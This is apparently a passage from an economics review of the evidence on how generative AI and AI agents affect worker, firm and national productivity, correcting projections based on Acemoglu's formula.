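Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations. This figure can't go into Acemoglu's formula because it is not a percentage of output. The gain was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory gain was distinguishable from zero.

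Here too, imprecise studies reported larger effects. Maier and colleagues then estimated how many unpublished studies were missing, and their estimate was zero. They suggest the pattern may reflect real differences between studies.

The average barely changed as they added studies in order of publication, from 2022 to 2025. They suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. This is weak evidence, because a running average changes slowly and studies are published well after their experiments. Cui and colleagues' 2025 paper, for instance, is about the Copilot of 2022 and 2023.

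### Newer AI models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested whether gains grow as models improve by giving people different models for the same work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a financial report or analysing a statistical test, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%.

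The 8% figure is not fully reliable because it mixes the difference between newer and older models with the difference between using AI and not using it. Merali dated each model by the months since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and assigned the group without AI to month zero. A separate calculation found that ten times more computing power in training cut task time by 6%, but this result was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

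Taking all 13 models together, Merali found that AI raised basic earnings per minute by 81%. Pay per acceptable task was fixed, so this measures speed. But people without AI took about 25 minutes per task, and the average for all participants was about 26, which is hard to reconcile with an 81% gain. The discrepancy may arise partly because people who finish very quickly greatly raise the average earnings per minute.

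Merali projects these results over ten years with a version of Acemoglu's formula. People with AI start at 1.81 times the output of people without it. If task times fall by 8% a year, this ratio reaches 1.81/0.92⁵, or 2.75, after five years, which is an output gain of 175%. Merali takes this midpoint as the average for the decade:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199, or 19.9%

The first number is the share of tasks exposed to AI and the last is the labour share. Merali leaves out Acemoglu's 23%, the share of exposed work on which using AI saves money. She explicitly assumes that it saves money on all exposed work, because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. There is a case for leaving out the 23%, since it came from custom-built vision systems. But without it, the calculation assumes that people use AI on every exposed task.

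The 175% figure is in the wrong units for Acemoglu's formula, which takes either a saving in labour cost (which can't exceed 100%) or a log change. A 175% increase in output is a ratio of 2.75, equivalent to a time saving of 64% or a log change of 1.01. The table shows how the projection changes with the log change and with the share of exposed work on which AI is cost-effective.

| Version | Gain per task | Share on which AI pays | Ten-year gain |
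|---|---|---|---|
| Merali's projection | 1.75 | 100% | 19.9% |
| Log change | 1.01 | 100% | 11.5% |
| Log change, Aghion and Bunel's share | 1.01 | 50% | 5.7% |
| Log change, Acemoglu's share | 1.01 | 23% | 2.6% |

Using the midpoint makes these figures too low, because the total gain over a decade depends on the level of productivity in the last year. On Merali's trend, the output ratio would be 4.2 by then, which would raise the last two rows to 8.1% and 3.7%. All the corrected figures still depend on the doubtful 81% starting point and on the 8% trend continuing for ten years.

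Merali also compared work by people using AI with answers from the models alone. On analytical and writing tasks, the grades for the models' own answers rose with computing power, and the best model scored above 6 out of 7. People who used the models scored about 4.35 on average, whichever model they had, so they made the strongest models' answers worse. If this holds more widely, experiments on AI assistance understate what firms could gain by letting a strong model do some tasks alone.

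### AI agents

Merali found little gain on tasks that required several steps and outside tools. But participants had ordinary chatbots with limited access to tools, so the study did not test AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task by themselves.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI agent at Alibaba. In August 2024, 302 customer-service workers supervised an agent that answered routine chats, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. Only 5.8% of chats were suitable for the agent. Those chats became 16.8% shorter, but the average length of all chats fell by 3.2%.

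More than half of the overall reduction came from chats the agent was not involved in. These became 1.8% shorter, apparently because workers could give them more attention, and customers rated them slightly higher. A calculation that counted only the tasks AI performs would miss this benefit. However, ratings for the chats suitable for the agent fell by 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

The agent finished 35% of its chats without help, and these were about 65% shorter than comparable chats with human workers. When a worker had to take over, the chat lasted longer than if a person had handled it from the start. An agent that needed help less often would therefore save much more time. Chat length is an imperfect measure of labour because workers handled about three chats at once and may spend almost no time on a chat that the agent finishes alone.

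Some of the most striking figures for the AI agents of 2026 come from software development at AI companies. According to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa estimates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. The comparison has no control group, and it is valid only if a line of code is worth as much as before, although agents may write longer code for the same job. Even if Kwa is right, the gain for the average worker is probably smaller, because people who build AI models for a living are unusually well placed to benefit from them.

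## Whether time saved on tasks becomes output in firms and the economy

Acemoglu's formula treats every hour that AI saves as an hour the economy can use to produce something else. But a worker may take the time off, or finish a draft early and then wait two days for a manager to approve it. In either case, a careful experiment would record a large gain on the task even though the firm would produce no more than before.

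### What workers do with the time

Bick, Blandin and Deming asked a large sample of Americans how much time generative AI saves them. According to Imas, users reported saving 5% to 6% of their working hours. The average across all workers, including those who don't use AI, is 1.4%, or just under seven minutes of an eight-hour day. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used such reports to calculate that AI may have raised US labour productivity by up to 1.1% to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. This calculation holds only if people spend the saved time working. Bick and colleagues point out that workers may instead take it as leisure, which makes their day easier but leaves output per paid hour unchanged.

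People may also spend the time they save on work that matters less. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent said that their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. METR also asked, in three ways, how much more valuable their work had become. One version asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them. The medians for the three versions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, so respondents reported a smaller gain in value (40% to 100%) than in speed (200%).

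METR expected a gap of this kind, because AI makes some tasks so much faster that people start doing them for the first time. Suppose a researcher used to spend eight hours a day on analysis. She now spends seven, and uses the last hour to build an interactive chart with AI that would have taken nine hours by hand. She does 16 hours' worth of work in eight, so her speed has doubled. But if the chart is worth only as much as two hours of analysis, the value of her day has risen from eight to nine, or by 12.5%. Estimates that start from workers' own reports of speed can overstate the gain in value in this way. Acemoglu's formula avoids this error if its weights are right, because it counts each task by its share of work before AI, when the chart had no share.

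Even the lower figures are respondents' own estimates. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many of the other respondents came from its staff's networks. Respondents put their value gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's trial from early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers down while they believed it was helping. METR's employees, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect published work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

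### Bottlenecks within a job

A programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review the code. How much this matters depends on the size of the gain. Suppose, again for illustration, that one task takes 40% of the time in a job, and that the job needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, so that extra output on one of them is useless by itself. If AI saves 40% of the time on that task, each unit of finished work takes

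0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84

of the original time. Output rises by 1/0.84 − 1, or 19%. The formula from Hulten's theorem instead multiplies the task's share by the log change in its output, which gives 0.40 × 0.51 = 0.20, equivalent to a 23% rise. The two answers are close.

If AI makes the task ten times faster, each unit of work takes 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.64 of the original time, so output rises by 56%, whereas the formula gives 151%.

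| Time saved on the task | Output gain for the job, fixed proportions | Output gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 40% | 19% | 23% |
| 64% | 34% | 50% |
| 90% | 56% | 151% |
| 100% | 67% | no limit |

Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption because most people can do somewhat more of the task that has become quick, so the true gain will usually lie between the two columns. Bottlenecks therefore make little difference for time savings like those in Acemoglu's estimate, but they could remove a large part of the gain in projections such as Merali's, which implies a time saving of 64% after five years.

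Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, expects checking AI's work to be the main bottleneck. Unlike a spreadsheet, a language model can invent plausible but wrong answers, so someone with the relevant knowledge has to verify them. Frey's example is Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, which filed a court motion containing fabricated citations that the opposing lawyers found before the firm did. If AI cuts the drafting of a report from 30 minutes to 18, and checking the draft takes six minutes, the time saved falls from 40% to 20%.

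Frey's objection is a good reason to lower the 40% figure from Noy and Zhang's writing study, but a weaker reason to lower the 14% figure from the customer-support study. In the writing study, many people submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and nobody was held responsible for mistakes afterwards. The customer-support study measured issues resolved per hour, so its figure already accounts for the time agents spent reading the suggestions.

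Firms can also reorganise work to remove a bottleneck, for example by replacing some code reviews with automatic tests. They can create new tasks too, which the formula leaves out because a task that nobody did before AI had no share of GDP. In a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which Imas summarises, about 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks, as had 17% of users in firms that actively encouraged AI use.

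It is less clear whether new activities raise productivity. Babina and colleagues found that US firms that hired more AI specialists grew faster. A typical difference in hiring was associated with about 20% higher sales over eight years. The growth came from new products, and sales per worker did not rise. The study shows that a firm can benefit from AI by expanding without becoming more productive, but its data stop in 2018, before generative AI.

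### Evidence from firms

Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official records for 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Where employers provided chatbots and training, 93% of workers had used AI on the job and 28% used it daily. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, the researchers found no effect on earnings, wages or recorded hours, and their confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 2%.

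The Danish study did not measure output, so it does not show that AI had failed to raise productivity, although economists sometimes read it that way. Productivity can rise while pay and hours stay the same, as when a clerk handles 10% more cases in the same hours for the same salary. The employer may keep the gain as profit, or customers may receive it as lower prices or faster service. The study does make it unlikely that workers had received much of any gain by late 2024, or that employers had used it to cut paid hours.

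Executives are in a better position to judge output. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or almost 0.5 percentage points a year. That forecast lies between Acemoglu's estimate, which corresponds to about 0.12 points a year of labour productivity if capital keeps pace, and Aghion and Bunel's, which corresponds to 1.2.

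Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 US financial executives how much AI had changed output per worker. The average answer for 2025 was 1.8%. The researchers also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, then subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. This indirect measure gave only 0.6%. For 2026, the executives expected 3.0% on the direct measure and 1.8% on the indirect one.

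Baslandze and colleagues think that revenue probably lags behind real improvements, and that it does not yet reflect better quality. The gain executives perceived in 2025 is about the same as the gain they expected revenue to show in 2026, which supports the idea of a lag. The executives may also overestimate what AI does for them, as METR's programmers did. Actual revenue for 2026 would help separate the two explanations.

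After removing the part due to extra capital, the indirect measure implies a TFP gain of about 0.5% in 2025 and an expected 1.5% in 2026. Together, these gains would be three times what Acemoglu predicts for a decade. But revenue is an imperfect measure of output, since it also rises when a firm raises its prices or takes customers from a competitor, and neither adds to what the economy produces. These figures are also averages, and at least three-quarters of the firms showed no gain on the indirect measure in 2025, which fits the finding of Yotzov and colleagues.

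The clearest positive result comes from a study of more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues estimated, according to Imas, that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average. Productive firms may adopt AI sooner, so simply comparing adopters with other firms would exaggerate its effect. The researchers therefore matched each European firm to similar American ones and used the American firms' AI adoption to predict the European firm's. This method fails if the types of firm predicted to adopt AI were becoming more productive for other reasons. Firms that spent more on training gained considerably more, which supports the view that AI raises productivity only alongside other changes.

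The 4% is the gain for adopters. If they produced a third of Europe's output, for instance, the economy-wide gain would be about 1.3%. Much of the data predates ChatGPT, so the figure covers older kinds of AI too.

### Movement between industries

When one industry becomes more productive, some of its workers eventually move to others. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each of whom can provide one unit of either accounting or nursing care, and people want equal amounts of the two whatever they cost. Fifty people therefore work in each industry. AI then doubles the output of every accountant. If workers can change jobs, 33 accountants and 67 nurses now provide about 67 units of each service, a third more than before.

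But accounting has shrunk from half of employment and spending to a third. If AI doubles accountants' output again, total output rises by only 20%. Economists call this declining contribution the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. If customers switched heavily to whatever had become cheaper, the improved industry's share would grow, and so would its contribution to total output.

Filippucci and colleagues prove in their appendix that the economy does better when workers move out of accounting, even though they have become so productive there. In the example, if nobody could move, 50 nurses would still provide 50 units of care. People would have no use for the additional accounting, so its price would collapse and the economy would gain nothing. In practice an accountant needs years to become a nurse, so the gain would start near zero and rise only slowly toward a third.

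The size of the improvement matters here, as it does within a job. The Baumol effect would be negligible for a 5% improvement in accounting, but it matters for estimates in which AI transforms a few industries, such as software and finance, and leaves others, such as care or construction, largely unchanged.

### US productivity data

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the customer-support study, argued that AI's effect had become visible in national statistics. New official figures had cut estimated US job growth by about 403,000, while output stayed strong. He calculated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, up from 1.4% a year over the previous decade. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports his view that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve.

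The J-curve is a theory of why a major technology may lower measured productivity before raising it. If 10 of a firm's 100 employees spend a year working out how to use AI, its sales may fall by 10%. Its measured productivity would then fall too, although those employees have developed valuable procedures and know-how, because statisticians do not count these as output. Measured productivity rises later, when the firm puts the procedures and know-how to use. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such hidden investment related to computers and software would raise the level of US TFP by 15.9%. Under this theory, large gains could follow weak early data, but such data are equally compatible with a technology that never delivers those gains. Only a direct measure of the hidden investment could distinguish the two cases.

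The 2.7% figure also turned out to be somewhat high. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an *Economist* article published in The Nightly, estimated 1.9% and noted that output growth has exceeded employment growth by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950. The official figure for all of 2025, in the March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), was 2.2%, down from 3.0% in 2024.

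In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI, though they expect large effects eventually.

The recent rise in labour productivity is also the wrong test of Acemoglu's formula, which predicts TFP. Fortune (2026) reported in May that labour productivity had grown solidly while TFP had barely risen since a surge after the pandemic. Part of the growth in labour productivity may come from firms running their staff and equipment harder, without better technology. Frey cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes this effect and shows growth of only 0.2% over a year. The AI boom can itself cause such a temporary rise, because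 data centre construction and higher share prices increase demand throughout the economy.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, had doubted that AI was visible in the aggregate data, but in March 2026 he came to agree with Brynjolfsson, citing the revised figures and the growing number of studies of businesses. In July he estimated that AI might have added about 0.5 points to productivity in total since 2019 (reported in 冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). This agrees with Korinek and colleagues' estimate of the TFP gain to date, which corresponds to a gain of 0.4% to 0.7% in labour productivity, although neither figure is a direct measurement. By November, Furman still believed that AI had begun to raise productivity slightly, but he called the signs "debatable and not large" (Furman, 2026, *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*).

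The latest US figures do not settle whether time saved on tasks becomes output. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), up from 1.4% in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, August 2026). Over the full year to the third quarter, it grew 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). That is about the same as the average since the end of 2019, so productivity growth has not picked up as AI use has spread.

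### Why the data cannot test a small prediction

The effect Acemoglu predicts, 0.07 percentage points of TFP a year or 0.12 points of labour productivity, is smaller than the errors in the statistics. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its figure for average annual productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, largely because it had overestimated the hours people worked. Similarly, McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles explain in *Q3 2026* that a new method of counting hours shows faster productivity growth in the United Kingdom than the old one did.

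Productivity growth also varies from year to year. In the United States it was 2.1% in 2021, −1.5% in 2022 and 2.0% in 2023. Suppose growth varies randomly around its trend with a standard deviation of one percentage point, which is less than in recent years. Even if economists knew exactly what the trend would have been without AI, a ten-year average would have a standard error of 1/√10, or 0.32 points. An effect of 0.1 points would be too small to distinguish from this random variation, and economists would need 400 years of data to make it twice the standard error.

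Economists also do not know how fast productivity would have grown without AI. US productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since 2019. That is 0.7 percentage points faster than the average between 2007 and 2019, and AI might account for some of the difference. But 2.2% is also the average since 1947, and compared with that longer period there is no extra growth to explain.

Under the same assumptions, about three years of data would be enough to detect a larger effect, such as the 1.2 points a year that correspond to Aghion and Bunel's baseline. Adding that to the two trends would give growth of 2.7% or 3.4% a year. The 2.1% growth over the latest year gives no sign that AI is already adding that much, but Aghion and Bunel's figure is a ten-year average, and the gains may come late.
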